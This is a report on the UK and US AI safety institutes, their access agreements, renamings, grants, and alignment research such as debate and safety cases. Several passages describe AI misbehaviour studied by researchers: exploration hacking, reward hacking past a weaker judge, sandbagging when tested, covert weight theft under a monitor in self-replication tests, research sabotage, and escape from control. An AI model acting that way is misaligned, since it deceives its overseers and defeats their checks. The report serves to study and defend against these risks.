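The Labour Party won the July 2024 general election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. He expected to legislate within a year.

The government never introduced the bill. In September 2026 Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that it had "yet to materialise" and that nothing had changed under Andy Burnham. Labour backbencher Alex Sobel had introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligence, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

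Narayan said in August that he would consider regulation to force companies to submit models for testing if necessary. In September the government rejected calls for a last-resort power to shut down a dangerous system, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). It argued that blocking a model in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. But officials were exploring "targeted interventions" for the most serious risks.

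In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. They found, for example, that it had no statutory power over access to models, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to stop a model's deployment. The committee recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, along with narrower laws against known risks.

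At the end of November, Burnham was still asking AI companies to be transparent, and he offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Two years after Kyle's announcement, the institute still had no legal power to make a company give it access to a model.

### Dependence on the companies' consent

Critics argue that a tester who needs a company's permission cannot be independent of it. A company has the most reason to refuse or delay testing when its model is especially worrying, and a tester who wants access to the next model has a reason not to embarrass the company over this one. The Commons committee added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the government and the company assess a model differently.

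The institutes and their ministers reply that cooperation works. British ministers say that working directly with developers lets the institute find vulnerabilities before a model is widely used. In ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique" and said the priority was public safety rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism". The argument has some merit, because a company can meet a legal duty with a basic version of its model and a few days' access, whereas a willing company can provide a version without safeguards and engineers to explain how it works.

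Some of the results that the institutes chose to publish were unflattering to Anthropic and OpenAI, which also suggests that relying on companies' consent has not made the institutes uncritical. Neither company is publicly known to have stopped cooperating because of these results.

The institutes can fairly claim independent judgement, because they choose their own tests and write their own conclusions, but their claim to independent access to models is much weaker. The public can easily miss this difference when a minister announces that Britain is testing the latest models, because people hear about the models the institute has received and may never hear about the ones it hasn't.

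A British law would help only partly. Parliament could require a company to submit its model before selling it in Britain, but the company might respond by launching there later. The committee acknowledged that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A law would give the institute a legal right against a reluctant company, but it would not settle what happens when the American government tells that company to refuse. In September 2026, refusal at the American government's direction was at least as serious a problem as companies' own reluctance.

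Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access. They want it to help British firms become trusted testers of AI, partly by setting requirements for government buyers. They also want it to do more research on how to verify and trace what AI agents do. Much of this work would continue even if a company or the White House withdrew a model. But the institute's knowledge of unreleased models is one of the main things it can offer that a university or private testing firm usually cannot, and it would be hard to replace.

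## Alignment research, testing software and grants

The British institute also does work that doesn't need any company's permission. It releases its testing software for free, studies alignment, runs experiments on how chatbots persuade people, and funds outside research. Geoffrey Irving brought the core of the alignment agenda from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When he left in 2026, some of the team left with him.

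### Inspect

In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, a free framework for evaluating language models. Without such a framework, each testing team has to write its own code to question a model, record the replies and mark them, and small differences in that code can make scores hard to compare.

An Inspect evaluation has three parts, according to the UK AI Security Institute's guide. The dataset is a list of samples, usually a table with the prompt in one column and the ideal answer in another. The solver produces an answer to each prompt, either by calling the model once or by running an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer marks the answer, for instance by comparing its text with the ideal answer or by asking another model to judge it.

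One example in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation tests whether a model can keep track of what people know. Hannah and Noah enter a patio where a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for it, and the target answer is "pantry". If the question were about Noah, the answer would be the bucket, because he left before the move. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, answer, then criticise and revise its answer. The scorer uses a model to judge whether the answer agrees with the target, so "she'd check the pantry" counts as correct. A tester can check whether the self-criticism helped by removing only that step.

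Inspect comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations. The collection began in 2024 with contributions from the institute, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, according to *inspect-evals 0.22.0* by Generality Labs, the London non-profit that now maintains it. VIPS's *Inspect AI*, a college teaching page, calls the framework a standard in AI safety and research circles. METR, formerly ARC Evals, stopped developing its own software and moved to Inspect, which is better evidence of that status.

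Inspect originated outside the safety community's research. Its lead developer, J. J. Allaire, had founded the statistics software company RStudio and would not count as a safety recruit.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. The writer starts with a broad claim, such as "this model will not sabotage the company's research", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on a test result, a proof or an open assumption.

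Irving started a safety case team soon after he arrived. In his farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that the institute later split it up because different risks needed different work. Companies already had safeguards against people who wanted help with biological weapons, so the institute could try to break those. When the institute began researching control, no developer had defences against a model that was trying to cause harm, so one team had to simulate the defences while another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring to defend against such models.

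Alignment was harder still, because no defence had been deployed and there was no agreed way to build one. Pfau (2025), a member of the alignment team, described in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* how the team used safety cases to find the missing pieces. Once researchers have split a broad claim into smaller problems, several groups can work on them at the same time, and a mathematician who has never studied AI safety can take one on without first learning the whole field.

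*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for departing from the engineering practice they borrow from. In safety-critical industries, a safety case helps engineers deal with hazards throughout a system's life, but many AI safety cases only justify a model that a company has already built. This criticism is fair for an argument that a finished model is too weak to help hackers. It applies less to the institute's alignment work, which covers training and continues through deployment but relies on methods that nobody has yet got working.

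### Debate between models

The institute's most detailed alignment proposal relies on debate. Irving proposed the idea at OpenAI in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) addresses scalable oversight, the problem of how people can reward a system for good answers when the answers are too complicated to check. In a debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, who rewards the more convincing one. In the paper's example, somebody asks where to go on holiday, and one system suggests Alaska while the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but can check how long one takes.

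The judge may have very little to check. Suppose one system defends a calculation of 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent identifies which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds the judge has only one step left to check. In theory this favours honesty, since a dishonest system has to defend every step against an honest opponent who needs to find only one error.

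In the paper's tiny experiment, a simple program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them, each arguing for a different digit.

Experiments with people went less well. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he had hired Beth Barnes, who later led ARC Evals, to try debate with human debaters at OpenAI. They argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answer. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules but got stuck on one that let a dishonest debater win with a false argument so long and tangled that neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the liar would ask what it was. In the calculation above, the opponent would not know which half to point to.

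Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way around these "obfuscated arguments" in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither system can locate the flaw, the estimator can lower the probability of every claim a little, which makes it hard for the prover to show that any one estimate is wrong.

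This works well only if the final answer doesn't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities, a condition called stability. Long arguments can easily fail it. If an answer needs 100 independent claims to be true, all of them will hold about 90% of the time when each has a 99.9% chance, but only 37% of the time when each has a 99% chance. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, but the method may not establish a true one. In 2026 Irving still said there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

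Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a company would have to show if it relied on this method. Irving was one of the four authors, all from the institute. They imagined an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. One copy answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The company would have to defend four claims:

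1. Training has continued until neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At that point, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The first claim fails if a model engages in exploration hacking, which means it avoids trying a winning strategy during training so that developers cannot reinforce it. Buhl and her co-authors suggested freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's rewards hardly fall, it probably wasn't holding back. They had several such ideas but no reliable method.

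The fourth claim is the reason for the isolated data centre. A company can tolerate a 1% error rate if the worst result is a bad research paper, but not if one error lets the system escape. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could yet use their sketch to make a strong argument for alignment.

### What experiments on debate have found

Much of the experimental evidence comes from outside the institute. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier results as mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no extra information.

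In their own experiments, 507 human judges assessed debates on unfamiliar scientific topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. In the main comparison, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. The gain from debate is encouraging, but each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored 50%.

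AI judges gained less from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. This is a problem for the method because training would need far more debates than people could judge, so AI would have to judge them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation from tests on code and logic. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique produced most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The theory, however, relies on a long exchange to let a weak judge check a strong system. Irving says the extra rounds don't help because the models lose accuracy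 after a couple of turns.

The best evidence so far comes from Google DeepMind, where Irving had led the Scalable Alignment Team. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hard maths problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers past the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

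The researchers had to limit the critic to at most 150 words. Without a limit, it learned to write at length and won almost every time, because the judge gave too much weight to long criticism. They could measure success only because maths problems have known answers, but debate is meant for questions where nobody can look up the answer. None of these experiments used a system whose reasoning no human could check.

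### The alignment team's departures

Irving left the institute to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, but remained an adviser. He founded Resolution, a non-profit whose main office is in Berkeley, with Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts of the institute's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, another alignment group. More of the institute's researchers were to join them. Jade Leung had also given up her full-time post by October, so neither of the two safety recruits among the institute's 2024 research leaders still works there full time.

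Resolution will continue the work on debate alongside other theories of alignment. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million, more than the institute's planned budget of £60 million this year. The founders chose not to join an AI company partly so that they could speak out if alignment proved harder than companies hoped.

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was still hiring for its alignment team, including someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents. Replacing the people who left may take a while. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the institute found it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior researchers.

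### Grants

The institute has three main grant programmes. For the Challenge Fund, the number of projects is an estimate from the size of the grants.

| Programme | Launched | Size of grant | Total | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | May 2024 | Up to £200,000 | About £4 million | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | Early 2025 | £50,000–£200,000 | £5 million | 25 to 100 |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £50,000–£1 million | £27 million | 60 |

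The Systemic Safety Grants fund research on protecting the systems in which people use AI, such as hospitals and power grids, rather than on the models themselves. C2D3's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* lists two public research funders as partners, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. Applicants could come from any field but had to be based in the UK. The figure of 20 awards comes from *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026), published on a website that lists grants. If the £4 million total is right, nearly every project received the maximum.

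The Challenge Fund is open to researchers worldwide and covers subjects such as cyber-attacks, misuse and safeguards. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* gave the fund's total as £5 million, and the UK AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* set the range of grant sizes.

The Alignment Project is much larger, and the alignment team sent it many of the problems the team had identified. It began with over £15 million. In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, bringing the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other funders include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported that Canada was funding four of the projects.

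More than 800 applicants competed in the first round of grants, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, across eight countries. One team, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, is using the economics of incentives to design rules for AI systems. Physicists at Stanford are working on a training method whose results would be easier to predict. The grants let the institute use the expertise of these researchers, few of whom would have taken a job there.

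Company funding raises the same concern as voluntary access, because the institute tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects were chosen, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The selection process also had expert reviewers and a moderation board. But the field is small, and roles overlap. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter on the project's advisory board. Bengio founded LawZero, which received one of the grants, and Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. These overlaps don't show that anyone improperly influenced an award, but it would help if the institute published how it handles such conflicts.

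In February the UK AI Security Institute promised to open a second round of *The Alignment Project* in the summer. By August, the institute said on the project's page that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there. The project had lost Holness-Tofts, who had led its strategy and operations and had earlier helped write an introductory course on effective altruism.

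### Persuasion and the International AI Safety Report

Chris Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist, was hired to lead the side of the AI Security Institute's work that includes research on persuasion. The main persuasion study, which the institute features on its home page, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments involved 76,977 people in Britain and tested conversations with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far people's views moved compared with a control group, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models had made.

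Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. A campaign could therefore change minds without collecting data on individual voters. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, and people who don't want to have that conversation are much harder to persuade.

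The institute also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, according to a summary of an interview with Irving (Rosa Del Mar, 2026). Governments commissioned the report at Bletchley Park to give them a shared account of the evidence on AI risks. Bengio chairs it, and the experts who write it decide what it says. The first full edition came out in January 2025. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition. Computer Weekly reported that it came out before the February 2026 summit in India.

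### American guidance and the testing taskforce

The US institute had no comparable research budget. In 2024 it tested models, wrote guidance for developers and brought together specialists from other agencies.

In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. "Dual-use" means that a model could help both a legitimate scientist and someone planning an attack. The draft gave developers voluntary advice. Before building a model, they should predict how people might misuse it. They should also plan how to manage that risk, protect the model from theft, measure what it could do, and release it only once the risk was under control. After release, they should watch for misuse and report what they found. A second draft, published in January 2025, five days before President Trump returned to office, added detailed advice on chemical,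 biological and cyber risks and said more about models that anyone can download.

The draft's advice to tie a model's release to its measured dangers resembles the company safety policies that ARC Evals promoted in 2023, when Paul Christiano was still connected with it. Christiano ran the American institute's safety work when it published the draft, so he probably had some influence on the advice, but many people contribute to government guidance.

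In November 2024 the institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. Its members came from the Departments of Defense (including the National Security Agency), Energy and Homeland Security, and from the National Institutes of Health. Much of what nuclear physicists and virologists know about weapons is classified, and the taskforce let the institute's testers ask people who already had clearance for help.

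## What the UK change from Safety to Security altered in 2025

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, five months before it launched the Alignment Project. He told the Munich Security Conference about the change and said the institute's work "won't change". But his department announced the same day that the institute would set up a team on crime, work with Ministry of Defence scientists, and not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

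### The timing and the government's reasons

Kyle made the announcement three days after the AI Action Summit in Paris ended. J. D. Vance, the US vice president, had told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain and the United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration. Axios learned the institute's new name before Kyle announced it and obtained a statement in which he called AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress".

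In the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, UK ministers said the new name would reflect the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They also gave an economic reason: if the institute made the public more confident in AI, more people and firms would use it, and the economy would grow.

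Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. He added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, but cited no evidence. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not people could download them. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful downloadable model in January, which may explain the instruction, but open-source models had been within the institute's remit since 2023.

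Kyle ended the letter by warning of a risk that the press release had left out. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he wrote that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He repeated the warning in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament of the same date, and said that the institute would be critical to dealing with the risk. He added that the new name reflected the priorities on which the institute's staff had "always focussed".

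### Mission and research areas

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ministers presented to Parliament that November, gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. A year later, in *Our First Year*, its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, described the mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI. The government's current *AI Security Institute* page replaces "empirical" with "scientific" and "safety" with "risks". The larger change of wording therefore came before Kyle's announcement.

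The next table compares the evaluation priorities of 2023 with the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which followed the renaming in 2025.

| Subject | Heading in 2023 | Heading in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Dual-use capabilities | Cyber misuse |
| Chemistry and biology | Dual-use capabilities | Dual-use science |
| Fraud and other crime | No separate heading | Criminal misuse |
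| Safeguards | System safety and security | Safeguard analysis |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Autonomous systems |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Dual-use capabilities; societal impacts | Human influence |
| Wider effects on society | Societal impacts | Societal resilience |
| Bias and discrimination | Societal impacts | None |
| Privacy | Societal impacts | None |

As Kyle had announced, the institute gave crime its own heading and dropped bias from the list. It also dropped privacy, which he had not announced. Most of its other work on society continued. The institute called its societal resilience programme a new activity for 2025 and planned to study people's overreliance on AI, changes in the labour market, and instability caused by AI agents interacting with one another. Its large experiment on political persuasion appeared in *Science* ten months after the renaming.

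Early press reports got some of this wrong. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025, in *Fortune*) reported that the institute was no longer watching societal risks and no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok". Both claims were reasonable inferences from the press release, which didn't mention loss of control, but the research agenda contradicts them.

### Research on loss of control

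If anything, the institute wrote more bluntly about loss of control after the change. In 2023, ministers said there "may be a risk" that people could no longer constrain advanced systems. In its 2025 agenda, the institute warned that models might increasingly be able to cause catastrophic harm on their own, and proposed to study whether they would try to escape human control permanently.

One institute project used 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. Researchers divided that ability into component skills and built a test for each, often with simulated websites and networks. In one test, a model has to do a legitimate job while secretly stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A second model watches for the theft.

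The institute also planned tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide its abilities. A model might do this when it recognises that it is being tested, or might behave well until a date when testing has probably ended. It might also misbehave so rarely that testers would probably miss it. If a model did something harmful in one of every 1,000 runs, 100 test runs would reveal no harm about 90% of the time.

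This work was under way throughout 2025. On 11 March, less than four weeks after Kyle's speech, AISI published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. In December, its director listed the self-replication tests and experiments on detecting sandbagging among the year's achievements (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). That year AISI also released ControlArena, software for AI control research, and agreed to work with Google DeepMind on monitoring models' written reasoning.

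UKAuthority, a website about public-sector technology, reported in *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* that the institute was putting more emphasis on technical solutions, including alignment and control. After the renaming, the institute's programme was at least as close as before to the field of the safety researchers it had hired since 2023.

### Grants, jobs and leadership

The institute continued its grants after it was renamed in February 2025. It named the winners of its Systemic Safety Grants seven weeks later, in April, and the much larger Alignment Project followed. Meyer noted that the institute had earlier invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services. After the renaming, new applicants had little reason to expect the same interest in bias.

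After the renaming, the AI Security Institute advertised jobs in both old and new subjects. *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* advertised for someone to lead the work on criminal misuse, along with a research scientist and an engineer. The institute was still hiring for alignment in October 2026. Advertisements don't show how it divided its existing staff, some of whom may have moved to work on crime and defence.

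The institute's leadership changed in the second half of 2025. In August Ollie Ilott, the founding director, was promoted to run all of DSIT's AI work, and Jade Leung began splitting her time between the institute and Downing Street (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Adam Beaumont of GCHQ became interim director. The news service MLex interpreted his appointment as a step away from safety and towards security and defence (*UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*).

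Beaumont knew more about national security than Ilott, but Ilott was a career official, not a safety researcher. Ilott's new job still covered the institute, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* page. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield continued to lead the institute's research.

Beaumont also held the post for less than a year. In August 2026 the government named Henry de Zoete director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. Burnikell had been head of safety at the 2023 taskforce, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell* profile, and later helped run the institute's research. His earlier career was in the civil service, so he wasn't recruited from the safety community, but his promotion doesn't suggest a break with the institute's past.

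### The criminal misuse team

The clearest addition was a team that works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. In 2023 the institute's priorities included cyber-criminality, but not fraud or child sexual abuse.

The team works out how criminals might use AI, then tests whether models would help them. For one set of tests, staff and other government experts wrote requests for technical help with crime. Some were openly criminal, such as asking how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing, while others could have had an innocent purpose. The staff reworded the requests to expand the set and gave them to several models. Another language model then sorted the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals.

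A large share of substantial answers would show that a model's safeguards were weak, but not that the model had made crime easier, because a fraudster might find the same advice with a search engine. The institute acknowledged that these early tests covered only single text requests and measured only whether a model complied. It planned to compare models' answers with what people could achieve using an internet search, and to test models that produce sound, images and video.

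In the February press release, ministers emphasised AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but the institute's research on the subject was less developed than this emphasis suggested. Its research agenda called the subject "one emerging area" that it was exploring.

### Defence scientists and AI Now's objection

The other addition was a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. It is unclear how new this was. The press release said the institute "will" work with Dstl, but Kyle's letter ten days later described a close collaboration already under way on dual-use science. The institute left the details of that work out of its research agenda, so the public can't see how much Dstl contributes.

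Heidy Khlaaf (2025) objected to the partnership on behalf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. She had led the cyber work for one of the taskforce's first partners in 2023, so she was not hostile to government testing itself. She argued that frontier models have security flaws that are hard to fix, and that an adversary might extract sensitive data used to train a military model. She feared that superficial checks in the name of security would give these systems "a clean chit" (official clearance) before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

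The government does not appear to have replied to Khlaaf directly. Kyle's description of the work with Dstl comes closest to a reply. It concerned the dangers of advanced models and did not mention approving them for military use. The institute refuses to certify any model as safe, which partly addresses the worry about official clearance, though a minister or general could still treat one of its tests as reassurance. Neither Kyle's description nor this refusal addresses Khlaaf's point about industry, because the institute still depends on companies for access.

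### The objection to dropping bias

When Rishi Sunak set up the institute, he said it would explore every risk "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* contrasted this promise with Kyle's announcement.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the newspaper that the narrower remit could leave many harms to people and society unaddressed, and that it was unclear whether anyone else in government had a plan for them. In 2023 the government had said that the institute's tests of societal impacts would build on work by several organisations, including his. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased systems in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full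 Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the move a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He thought the government would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms if it stopped examining that data itself.

In both the letter and the statement, Kyle answered that other parts of his department dealt with bias. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance (methods for checking that AI systems are trustworthy). The case for this division of labour is fairly good, because the best-known Dutch scandal involved a tax authority's software for scoring benefit claims, which an institute for frontier models would probably never have tested.

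But a frontier model can be biased too, and a company or council may use it to sort job applications or summarise complaints. The institute could test unreleased models, but Kyle didn't say that either programme would. His answer therefore left a gap before release, when a developer could most easily fix a problem.

The 2025 decision to stop focusing on bias may have changed the UK institute's stated remit more than its work. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. Neither these nor its two joint tests with the US institute later that year covered bias. Ilott and Leung listed "impacts on society" among the subjects of the institute's tests, so some unpublished work may have dealt with bias.

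Excluding freedom of speech from the institute's work was even less of a loss, since it had not been one of the four evaluation priorities in 2023. The institute had planned to study disinformation, and some American conservatives saw official work on it as a cover for censorship. Kyle's promise may have been meant to reassure them.

### The agreement with Anthropic

The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, which Kyle and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the day before. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) was mainly about using AI. The two sides would explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. They also intended to look at scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI, and support for start-ups and universities. The government could draw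 on Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses anonymised conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, to estimate how people use AI at work.

Under one paragraph of the memorandum, the institute would continue its research with Anthropic on the abilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum was voluntary, had no legal force and contained no promise about future government contracts. According to Anthropic, the department later chose the company to help build and pilot an assistant for the government's website, starting with help for job seekers.

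These were separate projects, but the institute belonged to the same department at the time. The department's officials now hoped to improve public services with products from a company whose models the institute tested. This was close to the kind of partnership that Khlaaf wanted testers insulated from. The agreement also benefited the institute by including a commitment to work with it, and Beaumont wrote that later agreements with OpenAI and Cohere included similar commitments. The government's interest in buying and promoting AI may therefore have helped the institute's testers keep their access.

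### Three explanations for the new name

Some observers thought the change was aimed at Washington. Meyer described it as part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Trump, and *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, in the trade publication Computing, also described Britain as following the American approach. The timing supports this view, as does the line about freedom of speech. But the US institute kept the word "safety" until June, so Britain was not copying a new American name. Axios noted that a bipartisan bill in Congress would have created a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" the year before, so the word had been losing favour in Washington before Trump returned.

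The new name made cooperation easier to describe in terms the Trump administration liked. In September 2025 the two governments signed a technology agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding*, and promised to advance the partnership between their institutes "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They also planned to exchange staff. But a year later the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models from the British institute.

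The crime team, the work with Dstl and Beaumont's appointment give some support to MLex's interpretation that Britain was really moving towards national security. Beaumont himself wrote that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit" in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's claim that nothing would change. But security had been part of the institute's work since 2023, when ministers wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope". In 2025 the institute expanded its security work, continued its research on loss of control and started its largest alignment programme.

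The comparison mostly supports the view that the change was in presentation, with a modest move towards crime and defence and a real but narrow loss of coverage of bias. Kyle's "won't change" was roughly right about the research that most of the institute's safety recruits had come to do, but wrong about the remit. Without figures for how many people worked on each subject, outsiders cannot tell whether the balance shifted further than the documents suggest.

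A third possibility is that the new name protected the existing programme. A minister who wanted to keep funding loss-of-control research had good reason to call it security in February 2025, especially if he also wanted to work with the Trump administration. The results fit this explanation, as does Kyle's decision to leave that research out of the Munich press release but defend it to Parliament ten days later. However, no public document shows that he intended the name to protect the programme, and he may simply have seen no reason to interfere with the researchers' plans.

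## What the US change to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation altered in 2025

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Much of the US AI Safety Institute's work was based on that order, but the institute stayed open and kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. By then it had lost its director and nearly lost much of its staff, and NIST had stopped asking its research partners for expertise in "AI safety".

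### Kelly's departure and the threatened dismissals

Elizabeth Kelly left the institute on 5 February, a year after Gina Raimondo named her director. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her exit left the institute's direction under Trump uncertain. She had been an economic adviser in Biden's White House, so her departure was probably widely expected. She later joined Anthropic, one of the two companies whose models the institute had tested under agreements she oversaw. Critics of the institutes' ties to companies worry about such moves, although the institute published unflattering results about Anthropic's model while she was director.

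A few days after she left, the institute's staff missed the AI summit in Paris, to which they had not been invited. On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that everyone on probation at NIST expected to lose their job soon. People at the agency were preparing for 497 dismissals. New federal employees usually spend at least a year on probation, when an agency can dismiss them more easily. Axios (2025) explained the next day that most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new.

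The institute's recent hiring explains the threatened layoffs at least as well as hostility to AI safety does, even though they came soon after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, was targeting probationary employees across the whole government. At NIST the same cuts threatened the staff of a programme to build semiconductor factories in the United States, which had nothing to do with AI safety. Fortune (2025) also noted that gutting the institute would not fit the views of the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier.

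The institute "narrowly" avoided major cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). It is unclear how many staff lost their jobs or left because they expected to lose them.

### The leaders of 2024

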